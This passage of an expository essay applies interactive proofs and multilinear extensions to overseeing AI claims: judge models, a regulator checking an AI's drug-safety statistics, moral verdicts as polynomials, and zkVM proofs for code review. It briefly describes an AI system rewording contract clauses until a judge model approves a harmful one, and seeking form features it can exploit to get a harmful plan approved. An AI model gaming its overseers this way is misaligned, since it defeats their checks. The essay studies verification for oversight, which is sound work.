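The encoding is also a problem. The formal definition encodes each question as a single field element, and the theorem requires a degree that grows only polynomially. As the clinic's example showed, a one-variable polynomial that gives both yes and no answers has a degree of at least half the number of questions, which is at least 2ᵐ for questions of up to m bits. Taken literally, the theorem therefore covers only yes/no oracles that always give the same answer. Chen and colleagues note that their protocols extend to longer answers, and an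 oracle that returns numbers can satisfy the definition. For example, one that squares its input has degree 2.

This encoding does have one attraction. In a field with exactly 1,048,576 elements, every element could represent one of the clinic's forms, so the panel could answer any query. The test would then be worthless, because S·d would be at least as large as the field for any program that asks two or more questions. In general, if there are N questions, the degree is at least N/2, and keeping the bound S·d/q below ε requires

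$$\frac{N}{q}\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{S}.$$

For a program with 1,000 questions and a 1% chance of error, at most one field element in 50,000 can represent a real question.

The paper's introduction describes a different extension, with one variable for each bit of the question. The theorem covers yes/no judgments only under this reading. The prover would commit to one query polynomial for each bit, and the verifier's single query would be a list of field elements. For the clinic, the degree d is at most 20. With 1,000 questions and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a false answer polynomial passes with probability at most 20,000/2¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁵.

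But the panel cannot answer this query. If the program asks about at least two different forms, some box is ticked on one but not the other, so the query polynomial for that box is not constant. It equals 0 or 1 at fewer than 2,000 field elements, so the chance that the verifier's one query is a form somebody could fill in is below 2,000/2¹²⁸, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁶. A database, unlike a panel, already contains all the entries needed to compute the value.

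The protocol also assumes that the verifier knows the program and lacks only the time to run it. This is plausible for the contract, where running the program means answering questions about each clause. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to break down into such questions.

### Opening the judge

All this assumes that we can only put questions to the judge. One might object that engineers could train a model on many human verdicts and make it the official judge. A trained model is a circuit, so they could arithmetize it, and a verifier could then evaluate the resulting polynomial at any field point.

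For ordinary circuits, Chen and colleagues use a theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier's time grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but only with a power of the logarithm of the total number of gates. This suits a neural network, which performs an enormous number of operations in relatively few layers. But the network's weights count as part of the input, so the verifier must either read all of them or rely on a commitment to them computed by someone it trusts. The same commitment can be used for any number of proofs. Such a proof is worthwhile mainly when a program consults the judge model very often, because for a single verdict the overseer could simply run the model.

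Cryptographers already replace oracles with concrete functions in this way. For some desirable kinds of short proof, the only known constructions use a random oracle. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner point out in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* that applications use a concrete function instead and no longer treat it as a black box. No theorem guarantees that this is safe. A judge model also has to meet a different requirement, since it must give correct answers, while a hash function that replaces a random oracle only has to be unpredictable.

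But a proof about a judge model, like any proof about a network's computation, shows only what the model output. It would reveal that a supplier had secretly substituted a cheaper model or altered a verdict, which could be valuable, but not that the model had approved a clause any competent lawyer would reject. If the model's verdicts matched lawyers' on 99.9% of clauses, a contract with 1,000 clauses would contain one misjudged clause on average. The AI system that writes the contract could cause much worse errors by trying different wordings until the model approved a harmful clause, and the proof that the model approved every clause would still be valid.

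## An empirical question, worked through

A database already contains its answers, so a computer that reads all of them can compute the extension's value at any field point. Suppose an AI system has analysed 1,048,576 patient records and tells a medicines regulator that a drug is safe. "Safe" is too vague to verify, so the regulator asks more narrowly how many of the records show a rash, how common rashes are among all the people who take the drug, and whether the drug causes them.

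### Counting cases in fixed records

We can number the records from 0 to 1,048,575 and write each number in binary with 20 bits. These bits only give a record's place in the file, whereas in the clinic's case they described a patient. Let f be 1 for records that show a rash and 0 for the others. The multilinear extension of f has 20 variables, and the sum of f over all Boolean points is the number of rashes. The AI system can prove this number with the sumcheck protocol. If the protocol uses the integers modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a false count goes undetected with probability at most about 20/2⁶¹, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁸.

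The regulator still needs the extension's value at one random field point. Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011), in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, showed how to get it in a single pass over the data, without storing them. At a fixed point r, the value is the sum of the weights of all records that show a rash, so the regulator can proceed as follows:

1. Before the records arrive, choose a random point r, keep it secret, and start a running total at 0.
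2. Whenever a record shows a rash, add the weight of that record's number at r to the total.
3. After the last record, the total is the extension's value at r.
4. Run the sumcheck protocol with the coordinates of r as the random draws, revealing each one only after the AI system has sent its message for that round.

The regulator keeps 21 numbers, the 20 coordinates and the total, which take up 168 bytes.

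For a small example, take eight records, arithmetic modulo 11 and r = (5,7,2). If records 011, 101, 110 and 111 show a rash, f is the majority function again, and the total ends at 7, the value we found before:

| Record | Weight at (5,7,2) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 10 | 10 |
| 101 | 6 | 5 |
| 110 | 9 | 3 |
| 111 | 4 | 7 |

If a doctor later withdraws the diagnosis in record 101, the regulator can subtract 6 to get the new value, 1, without rereading the other records. This works only if the regulator learns of every change.

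If the AI system knew r in advance, it could send false polynomials that agree with the true ones at the coordinates the regulator will draw. The regulator therefore needs a new secret point for each later question, and must have prepared it during the same pass over the data. Cormode and colleagues note that the regulator can also ask several questions in parallel with one point.

The regulator doesn't need the protocol for a simple count, because it can count the rashes as it reads the records. The protocol is useful when the regulator chooses its question after reading them. Suppose the records are in order of admission, and the regulator later wants the number of rashes in March. It can run the protocol on the product of the extension of f and the extension of a function that is 1 for the March records and 0 for the rest. The second extension is easy to evaluate at r, because any range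 of record numbers splits into a few dozen blocks whose members share their leading bits. The product has degree 2 in each variable, so the chance of missing a false answer doubles to 40/2⁶¹.

In the experiments by Cormode and colleagues, a verifier on a single processor core handled about 21 million updates per second, so a million records would take about a twentieth of a second. The verifier needed less than a kilobyte of memory, and the proofs were also under a kilobyte, excluding any list of records requested. When the researchers tampered with the prover's messages or computed proofs from slightly altered data, the verifier rejected every proof.

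### Could the web be the oracle?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle in their one-query protocol could be a database such as the web, since any database has a low-degree extension. But the extension's value at a random field point depends on practically every entry, so someone the verifier trusts must have read the entire database.

Their protocol makes a single query at a point that depends on the program's questions, so the trusted reader can't prepare the value in advance. The reader could read the whole database again for each proof. A more efficient solution is for the prover to establish the value with a further run of sumcheck, which can end at a secret point where the reader has already computed the extension. One pass over the database is then enough for as many proofs as the reader has secret points, provided that the reader learns of every later change.

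A hospital registry can meet these conditions, but the web cannot, mainly because it is not a fixed table. Pages change all the time, some look different to different visitors, and nobody reports the changes to a central reader. If the prover's copy differs from the verifier's in a single entry, the verifier may reject an honest proof. The two parties could agree on a frozen copy, but the proof would then be about that copy rather than the live web. Size is a lesser problem. Cormode and colleagues estimated that their prover would need about 200 minutes for a terabyte of internet addresses, roughly as long as it takes to read them from disk.

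### From the records to the population

If the million records were a random sample of everyone who takes the drug, the share with a rash in the sample would estimate the share among all users with a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points. But the sumcheck protocol cannot show that the sample is random. A company could have left out the hospitals with the most rashes, and the count of the remaining records would still be correct.

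The regulator therefore needs its own sample of patients. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) points out that verification is impossible without any access to the true distribution. A prover can still reduce the amount of work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) counts the work of finding a case separately from the work of judging it. For the drug, finding a case means recruiting a random patient, and judging it means having a specialist decide whether the patient has a rash.

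In the simplest version of the protocol, the regulator draws a random sample of patients and sends their files to the AI system, which returns a judgment for each. The regulator checks that the average is close to the claimed rate, then has its own specialist judge a few randomly chosen patients again. If the claimed rate is far from the true rate, either the average won't match the claim or a noticeable share of the judgments must be false.

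Suppose the regulator wants to accept a correct rate and reject one that is off by more than a percentage point, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. With the prover's help, it needs about 350,000 patients by the formula of Couteau and colleagues, but its specialist has to judge only about 1,500 of them. Working alone, it would need only about 74,000 patients, but the specialist would have to judge them all. The prover is therefore useful only if judging a patient costs much more than recruiting one.

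Under any protocol, the verifier needs on the order of 1/g² patients to tell apart rates that differ by g, however long it talks to the prover. Couteau and colleagues prove this by considering a dishonest prover that behaves exactly as an honest one would if its claim were true, inventing the data the honest one would have collected. Its behaviour then gives the verifier no information about the true rate, so the verifier must rely on its own sample. The bound does not apply to rates close to 0 or 1. If the claim is that rashes never happen, the regulator can examine 300 random patients and reject the claim if any of them has one. If the true rate is above 1%, the regulator will wrongly accept the claim less than 5% of the time.

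Doctors will sometimes disagree about what counts as a rash. Couteau and colleagues have a version of the protocol that lets two evaluators disagree, but only on a share of patients smaller than half the gap. With a gap of one percentage point, disagreement about 0.4% of patients makes the required sample 25 times as large as with no disagreement, and at 0.5% the guarantee no longer holds.

All of this assumes the regulator can draw patients independently from the real population. If people who develop a rash stop taking the drug and never return to the clinic, they will be missing from the regulator's sample too.

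### Claims about patterns and predictions

The AI system might also make a claim about the whole distribution, such as how many combinations of conditions occur among the patients. Testing many such properties without help takes a number of samples nearly proportional to N, the number of possible combinations. Herman and Rothblum reduce this to roughly √N, ignoring factors that depend on the precision and on log N. For 20 tick-boxes, √N is 1,024.

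In their approach, the prover commits to a complete list of N probabilities, and the verifier uses its own samples to check that the list is close to the true distribution. The rest of the proof concerns the list, which is an ordinary table. The method requires independent samples and a standard cryptographic assumption, and the honest prover needs about N samples. That last requirement is sometimes unavoidable. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, asked whether an analyst who has only tested a property can prove the result with little extra data. They showed that, for several natural properties, no proof system lets the verifier use fewer samples than a tester while the prover uses fewer than it would need to learn the distribution.

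Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, object that even √N samples are often more than a verifier could realistically have. They found that the number needed depends on what the prover claims. If the claim is that rashes are spread evenly over all N combinations, the verifier needs about √N samples, even with several provers. The even distribution is fixed in advance, so the verifier could simulate the honest prover itself, and having one doesn't help. But if the claim is that rashes are far from evenly spread, a constant number of samples is enough, whatever N is.

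A simple test shows how this is possible. The regulator secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the AI system the combination of a real patient with a rash or one chosen at random from all N. If rashes are concentrated in certain combinations, a system that knows which ones can guess the source correctly more than half the time. If rashes are spread evenly across combinations, no system can guess correctly more than half the time.

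Suppose instead that the AI system supplies a rule for predicting who will get a rash. The regulator can estimate the rule's error rate by trying it on a modest number of random patients. It is much harder to judge whether that error rate is good, since 15% may be excellent if rashes are hard to predict, or poor if a simple alternative does better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, therefore studied how to prove that a rule is nearly as good as the best one in a given class.

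The results depend on the class. For one class, the verifier needs far fewer samples than learning a good rule would take. For another, whose rules are weighted sums of a few parities, the prover must choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier can use random samples. This would be hard in medicine, because the prover would need the outcome for any combination of conditions it chose, and there may be no patient with that combination. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verifying takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) later developed general tools for such protocols and applied them to further classes.

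Goldwasser and colleagues also explain why an ordinary proof of computation would not be enough here. It can show that a company trained a model exactly as promised, but the model may still be bad if the training data were skewed.

### Whether the drug causes the rash

To say whether the drug caused a patient's rash, we need to know what would have happened without it. The table for this question has two entries per patient, the outcome with the drug and the outcome without it. Every patient either took the drug or didn't, so we can never observe half of the 2,097,152 entries. The extension's value at a typical field point depends on every entry in the table. For a future patient, both entries are missing.

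Suppose half the patients in the records took the drug, and 6% of them had a rash, compared with 4% of the others. Here are two possible explanations:

- The drug raises everyone's risk by two percentage points.
- The drug has no effect, but doctors prescribe it mostly to frail patients, who get a rash 8% of the time, while other patients get one 2% of the time. If two thirds of those who take the drug are frail, and one third of those who don't, the rates are again 6% and 4%.

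If the records don't mention frailty, both explanations produce the same distribution of records. The regulator could verify every count and sample any number of additional patients without learning which explanation is right.

A randomized trial would distinguish them. If a coin toss decides who takes the drug, the average effect is the difference between two rates, and the regulator can verify each rate with the methods above if it trusts the coin tosses. Even a perfect trial would not answer the question about individuals. With rates of 6% and 4%, the drug might have caused a rash in 2% of patients and prevented none, or caused a rash in 6% and prevented one in another 4%.

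The regulator can't verify a forecast for a single new patient before the outcome is known, but it can verify a claim about many forecasts. One such claim is that among patients to whom the AI system assigns a 6% risk, about 6% get a rash. Couteau and colleagues show that this calibration claim reduces to two rates.

One way to get a complete table is to write a simulator, a program that takes a patient's description, the choice of treatment and some random bits, and computes whether a rash occurs. We can run it on the same virtual patient with and without the drug, so no entry is missing. Because it is a program, we can also arithmetize it. The rash rate is the fraction of random strings that lead to a rash. With the protocol of Couteau and colleagues, a verifier that can choose the random bits can check this rate with a prover's help, without looking inside the simulator. For a gap of g,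 this takes only on the order of 1/g runs. If the gap is one percentage point, that is about a hundred runs instead of ten thousand patients, ignoring constant factors.

But the result is about simulated patients. If the simulator's probability for every event is within τ of the real one, the real population's rate may differ from the simulated rate by up to τ. We need real patients to establish τ, and it must be very small for the bound to be useful for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the simulated patients and τ is one percentage point, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows the group's rate to be off by 50 percentage points. Even τ = 0 would not settle what causes the rash. We could build a simulator on each of the two explanations above, and both would reproduce the records perfectly. But if the patients stopped taking the drug, their rate would fall from 6% to 4% in the first simulator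 and stay at 6% in the second.

Even for the simple count, the answer that agrees with the record may not be the true one. Suppose 60,000 of the patients had a rash, but their doctors ticked the box for it in only 52,000 cases. An AI system that claims 52,000 will pass the sumcheck protocol. If a more capable system finds the other 8,000 rashes in the doctors' handwritten notes and reports 60,000, the regulator will almost certainly reject its answer.

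## An ethical question, worked through

Nobody keeps a list of permissible acts the way a hospital keeps a registry with one entry per patient. To write a moral question as a polynomial, we therefore have to choose which features of an act matter and then decide the answer for every combination of those features.

Take three features: the act breaks a promise (b), it harms someone (h), and the person affected consented (c). Suppose an act is permissible if it breaks no promise and harms nobody without their consent. With 1 for permissible, the gate rules give

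$$(1-b)\bigl(1-h(1-c)\bigr)=1-b-h+hc+bh-bhc.$$

An act with none of the features is permissible, and either a broken promise or a harm is enough to make an act wrong. The term hc restores permission when the person consented to the harm. The last two terms are needed because a yes/no answer can't go below 0. Without them, an act that broke a promise and also harmed someone without consent would get the value −1. If we counted objections instead of giving a verdict, the polynomial would be b + h − hc, whose only interaction is between harm and consent.

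At degree 1, each feature adds a fixed weight. With 20 features, as in the clinic example, that takes 21 coefficients, compared with 211 if pairs can interact and 1,048,576 if any group can.

### Adding up reasons

Philosophers often compare moral deliberation to a pair of scales. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* states the idea as a formal model. Each feature has a weight, the weights for and against an act add up, and one ought to do the act if the total is positive. A reason's weight never depends on which other reasons are present.

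The total has degree 1, but the verdict depends on whether the total passes a threshold, which can raise the degree to the number of variables. If an act is permissible only when it violates none of 20 prohibitions, the total is the number of violations, but the verdict has degree 20. So even if ethics is additive, moral verdicts can have a high degree.

Some rules don't fit the model even with a threshold. In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb goes off if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in different positions. Both are now up, and two villains each plan to flip a different one. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do. If each villain's success counts as +1 and failure as −1, with weights v and w, the total must be negative in both cases where we shouldn't panic. That requires v + w < 0 when both succeed and −v − w <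 0 when both fail, and adding the two gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. Keeling grants that a defender of additivity has a good reply, which is that the reason to panic is the explosion, not either villain's success.

His main objection uses more ordinary cases. A witness may be asked whether she saw both defendants enter a bank, or at least one of them. If she saw only one, two equal weights cancel and the total is 0. The model has to treat ties the same way everywhere, so it gets one of the two questions wrong. We could always get the right answer by adding a third feature, q, for "the question asks about both", and having the witness say yes if x + y − q is at least 1. (This is the majority function again, with 1 − q as the third vote, so the verdict has degree 3.) But the wording of a question is hardly a reason for or against anything, and Keeling argues that adjusting the total with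 a constant doesn't save the additive model as an account of reasons.

### Comparing paired cases

In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. One drowns the boy, while the other finds him already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that such arguments assume additivity. Suppose the wrongness of an act includes the terms αk + βkm, where k is 1 for killing and 0 for letting die, and m is 1 if the motive is malicious and 0 if not. Both of Rachels's men are malicious, so the pair shows only that α + β = 0. Without malice, the difference in wrongness between killing and letting die is α, which could be large. One pair of cases reveals the difference everywhere only if β is 0. Kagan saw no reason why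 the function that turns features into a verdict should add them rather than, say, multiply them.

The number of pairs needed depends on the degree. With 20 features, there are 524,288 pairs of cases that differ only in k. If the measure of wrongness has degree 2, the difference that k makes has degree 1 in the other 19 features, so 20 well-chosen pairs determine it. At degree 3, it takes 191 pairs. Comparing paired cases is therefore sound if we know a bound on the degree, but we can't get that bound from the pairs themselves.

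G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes organic unities. In an example in the spirit of Kant, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. With g for virtue and h for happiness, the value could be −h + 2gh, and no weighted sum of g and h has the same effect.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that what matters here is whether people get what they deserve. If we make that a feature, its value is 1 − g − h + 2gh, which is 1 when virtue and happiness are both present or both absent, and the interaction becomes part of the feature's definition. Schwarz regards additivity as a constraint on how to theorize about value, so when our values are not additive, he thinks we should revise our list of what ultimately matters. This is always possible, because we could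 treat every product of features as a feature of its own and get a polynomial of degree 1 in 1,048,575 features. But an overseer would still have to judge whether each new feature is present, and "gets what she deserves" is harder to judge than "is happy".

### Features that change direction

Jonathan Dancy's holism goes further than Moore's view. It says that any reason could function differently in some other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. A receptive audience enables the reason to make the remark, offensiveness may defeat it, and an unduly sombre mood may intensify it.

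All of this is easy to write as a polynomial. With f for funny, a for a receptive audience, o for offensive and s for sombre, the force of the humour might be

$$f\,a\,(1-o)(1+s),$$

which has degree 4. Replacing 1 − o with 1 − 2o would turn the humour of an offensive remark into a reason against making it. This is essentially the first reply from generalists, who think that morality rests on principles. Reasons may depend on context in a regular way, and a formula that describes how they do so is itself a principle. Dancy answers that under holism such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Roger Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, argues that Dancy's examples involve only derivative reasons, and that some features do seem constant. If an act makes an animal suffer, for instance, that always counts against it.

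The harder challenge is to the list of features. Particularists such as Dancy deny that morality depends on principles, and one version of the view holds that no finite set of principles explains all moral truths. Suppose our form has a box for consent, and two acts differ only in that one person consented freely and the other under threat. The acts get the same ticks but deserve different verdicts, so no single entry in the table is correct for both, and no polynomial in these features can give the right verdicts. We can add boxes for threats, deception, age and drunkenness. Generalists expect the list to end. They argue that people with good judgment handle new cases reliably, and could not do so unless a finite number of considerations interacted in regular ways. Critics reply that good judgment may be a wide-ranging skill that does fail in utterly novel circumstances. An AI system trying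 to get a harmful plan approved would have reason to look for features that the form leaves out.

Particularists and generalists mostly agree on the weaker claim that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. A function from complete descriptions to verdicts therefore exists. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides deny that this function counts as a principle, because it is an enormous list of cases, full of irrelevant detail, that explains nothing. The multilinear extension computed from a list of answers likewise encodes the list without explaining the answers.

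Selim Berker argues that if no finite expression describes how reasons combine to give a verdict, it is unclear what "counts in favour" means. If he is right, particularists must accept some finite rule. But a finite rule may still have a high degree, and philosophers may know that one exists without being able to write it down.

### Multilinear utility

Decision analysts have used multilinear polynomials to represent values since the 1970s. Ralph Keeney introduced the main condition for doing so, utility independence, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971). An attribute is anything a decision maker cares about, such as cost or lives lost. It is utility independent of the other attributes if preferences among gambles on it alone stay the same whatever values we fix for the others.

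Give each attribute its own utility uᵢ, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. If attribute i is utility independent, then for any fixed levels of the others, the overall utility is a constant plus a positive multiple of uᵢ. The constant and the multiple may both depend on the other attributes. If this is true of every attribute, the overall utility is a straight-line function of each uᵢ separately, which makes it multilinear. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, gives the general form, which Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook:

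$$u=\sum_i k_iu_i+\sum_{i<j}k_{ij}u_iu_j+\dots+k_{12\dots n}\,u_1u_2\cdots u_n.$$

There is one scaling constant for every non-empty group of attributes, or 2ⁿ − 1 in all. Utility independence fixes the direction in which an attribute matters, but how much it matters may differ with each combination of the others. To find all the constants, the decision maker must evaluate every outcome in which each attribute is at its best or worst level. The utility function is the multilinear extension of those evaluations. If an attribute is at an intermediate level with uᵢ = 0.4, the decision maker is indifferent between that level and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best level and a 60% chance of the worst. This is the probability reading again, which works only over the real numbers.

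Every function of yes/no features is multilinear, so for these features utility independence adds only that no feature can make an outcome better in some cases and worse in others. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) explicitly requires the multiple to be positive. Happiness fails this condition in the Kantian example because its multiple is 1 for the virtuous and −1 for the vicious. If Dancy's holism is correct, every feature could fail it.

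Stronger conditions reduce the number of constants:

| Condition | Form of the utility function | Constants for 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear | 1,048,575 |
| One attribute is utility independent, and its trade-off with any other ignores the remaining ones | Additive or multiplicative | 20 |
| Only the odds for each attribute matter, not how they are combined | Additive | 20 |

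Two gambles can test the last condition. The first gives an even chance of a virtuous, happy person or a vicious, unhappy one. The second gives an even chance of a virtuous, unhappy person or a vicious, happy one. The odds of virtue and of happiness are the same in both, so additivity requires indifference between them, but anyone with the Kantian view prefers the first.

In the multiplicative form, 1 + ku is the product of the factors 1 + kkᵢuᵢ, and the kᵢ determine k. This form has degree 20, the maximum, but needs no more constants than the additive form. A verifier who knew the constants could evaluate it at any field point with a few dozen multiplications, so a short formula matters more here than a low degree. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, considered the additive and multiplicative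 forms the practical ones for four or more attributes. Placing one such function inside another allows some further interactions but requires a few more constants.

In an example about fire engines, Panchal combines the utilities of the first and second ladder trucks' arrival times as 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂, where each utility ranges from 0 for immediate arrival to −1 for 20 minutes. The weight of the second truck rises from 0.19 to 0.34 as the first truck's delay increases from 0 to 20 minutes. The constants came from questions such as which arrival time for the second truck would make up for a one-minute delay of the first, and answers such as "5.7 minutes" are obviously rough.

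Symmetry also reduces the number of constants needed. Liesiö and Vilkkumaa (2021), in *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis*, study the choice of a set of projects. If it doesn't matter which project produces which outcome, the number of constants grows only in proportion to the number of projects. In ethics, the counterpart would be impartiality between people. If all that matters is how many of 100 people an act saves, we need only 101 values instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The degree may still be 100, as it was for the vote among 100 reviewers.

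### Interactions in people's judgments

Psychologists can measure interactions by varying two features of a story independently. Joshua Greene did this with variants of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves five. Approval rates he published in 2013 for four of the variants were:

| | Death is a side effect | Death is the means of saving the five |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses no muscular force on the victim | 87% | 59% |
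| Agent uses muscular force on the victim | 81% | 31% |

The table can be written as the polynomial 87 − 6f − 28m − 22fm, where f stands for force and m for means. Adding the separate effects would predict 53% approval for pushing someone to his death to stop the trolley, 22 points more than the actual rate. The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Adding the effects in log-odds, a common scale for percentages, would predict about 48%, which is closer to the actual rate. When Bence Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries (2022), they found the effect of force everywhere. They also found the interaction in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern ones was inconclusive.

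The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, averaged over the other attributes. But an average effect doesn't reveal interactions. The effect of age could be 49 points in every dilemma, or 98 points in half and zero in the rest. A feature that helps in half the cases and hurts equally in the other half, like happiness in the Kantian example, would have an average effect of zero.

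Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths (2020) looked for what such averages miss. They trained a neural network on part of the same data and examined the cases where it predicted people's choices much better than a simple model that assigned each character a value. One pattern they found, and then confirmed separately, was an interaction between age and crossing the road illegally, which counted against adults but much less against children.

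Most studies of language models have copied the averaged design. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all released by 2023, on Moral Machine dilemmas. The models' preferences broadly resembled people's, for instance in sparing humans over pets, but were often more extreme. The fits by Kang and colleagues measure interactions between the words of a prompt, not between moral features.

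These experiments vary only a few features at a time, and the researchers chose those features in advance. They show that some interactions exist, but they cannot show that there are only a few interactions among 20 features, let alone in an open-ended list.

### From survey answers to a table of verdicts

Suppose, however, that approval rates for acts with 20 features did have degree 2. We could then survey people about the 211 acts with at most two features and calculate the rates for all the others. The rate for the act with all 20 features would be 171 times the rate for the act with none, minus 18 times the sum of the 20 single-feature rates, plus the sum of the 190 two-feature rates. If the survey results had independent errors, each with a standard error of one percentage point, the standard error of the calculated rate would be about 190 points.

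A better design spreads the questions over random acts. A million yes/no answers would then estimate every rate with a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But a proof needs exact values at field points, which the respondents, like the clinic's panel, can't supply. Officials could instead round the 211 coefficients and declare the resulting formula the standard. A verifier could evaluate that formula at any field point, and a proof would then show that a plan met the declared standard. It would not show that the standard was right, which depends partly on what moral judgments are about.

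Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view there is a correct table, at least if the features are complete. Surveys are evidence about the table, much as doctors' diagnoses are evidence about rashes, and a majority can be mistaken. It is hard to find out which judges are reliable, because no laboratory test can settle a disputed case.

Anti-realists deny that there are such independent facts, but they disagree about what follows. If moral truth depends on the attitudes of a person or a community, a survey may measure the right thing, but each community has its own table. In the Moral Machine data, for example, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere. If moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts, people can still argue about which attitudes to hold and adopt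 a table together. Error theorists think all claims of right and wrong are false, so for them any table is a convention to be judged by its usefulness. In each case someone has to decide whose attitudes count, and whether to use people's current attitudes or those they would have after reflection.

Neither position settles how many interactions there are. R. M. Hare denied that moral knowledge exists but thought moral judgment follows universal principles, while David McNaughton combined realism with particularism.

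Combining several people's judgments creates further interactions. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, describes group utility functions that use each member's utility in place of an attribute. The general form needs a constant for every subgroup of people, and someone has to choose these constants too. Voting avoids that choice but can raise the degree. Suppose one judge condemns every act that breaks a promise, another every act that causes harm, and a third every act done without consent. Each judge's table has degree 1, but the majority's table has degree 3. Each judge disagrees with the majority on two of the eight possible combinations of these features.

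## A code-review question, worked through

For the ethical question, officials had to declare a formula before a verifier could check anything. A program doesn't need one, because its text already determines each step it takes on every input. This makes code review the everyday case best suited to these proofs.

Suppose an AI system proposes a change to an image editor. A new function takes the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and returns their average. It computes (a + b)/2 and drops any remainder. The project's maintainers, who decide what enters the code, have to decide whether to merge the change. They may ask:

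- what the function returned on a particular input
- whether it meets a written specification on every input
- whether the specification is what they want, and whether they can maintain the code and run it safely

### What a single run returned

If the processor stores each number in 8 bits, a sum of 256 or more wraps around and loses 256. For the inputs 200 and 100, the processor keeps 44 instead of 300, and the function returns 22 instead of 150.

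To prove that this run returned 22, the prover records every intermediate value and shows that the record satisfies a set of polynomial equations over a finite field. Let s be the stored sum, k the lost carry, m the result and r the dropped remainder:

| Requirement | Equation | Values in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with wraparound | a + b = s + 256k | 200 + 100 = 44 + 256 |
| The carry is one bit | k(k − 1) = 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
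| Halving | s = 2m + r | 44 = 2 × 22 + 0 |
| The remainder is one bit | r(r − 1) = 0 | 0 × (−1) = 0 |

The record must also show that s is between 0 and 255. A finite field has no order, so no single comparison can express this. According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026), the usual solution is to split values into bytes and look up each byte in a table of valid ones. Without this check, a dishonest prover could choose k = 0, s = 300 and m = 150, and every equation above would hold even though the function did not return 150, the true average.

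Zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, produce such proofs for ordinary programs, usually ones compiled for an open processor design called RISC-V. Wen and colleagues describe a real bug of this kind in one of them, OpenVM. In an instruction to add −1, RISC-V encodes the −1 as 4,095, but 8,191 also satisfied OpenVM's equations. Ordinary testing misses such bugs because honest runs still give the right output. The researchers used a tool that tampers with the records and compares runs with a reference processor. They found 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, and the developers have since fixed them. So even a proof about a single run depends on someone having translated the processor's rules into equations correctly.

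A long run produces a long record. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes it as a table with one row per clock cycle, so the cost of proving grows with the length of the run. The verifier can still check all the rows at once. Take the equation k(k − 1) = 0, which must hold in each of N rows. Label the rows with N field elements whose N-th power is 1, and let K be the polynomial of degree below N that equals each row's k at that row's label. The equation holds in every row exactly when there is a polynomial Q with

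$$K(x)\bigl(K(x)-1\bigr)=Q(x)\,(x^N-1).$$

The prover commits to K and Q, and the verifier tests this identity at one random point. If k is wrong in even one row, the two sides are different polynomials of degree below 2N. With a million rows and 2¹²⁸ field elements, they agree at the random point with probability below 10⁻³².

The theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which Chen and colleagues use for ordinary circuits, takes another route and needs no commitments. Arrange a circuit in layers, with the output in layer 0 and the input in the last layer. Let Ṽᵢ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i. Every gate adds or multiplies two values from the next layer, so

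$$\tilde V_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Bigl[\mathrm{add}_i(z,b,c)\bigl(\tilde V_{i+1}(b)+\tilde V_{i+1}(c)\bigr)+\mathrm{mult}_i(z,b,c)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(b)\,\tilde V_{i+1}(c)\Bigr],$$

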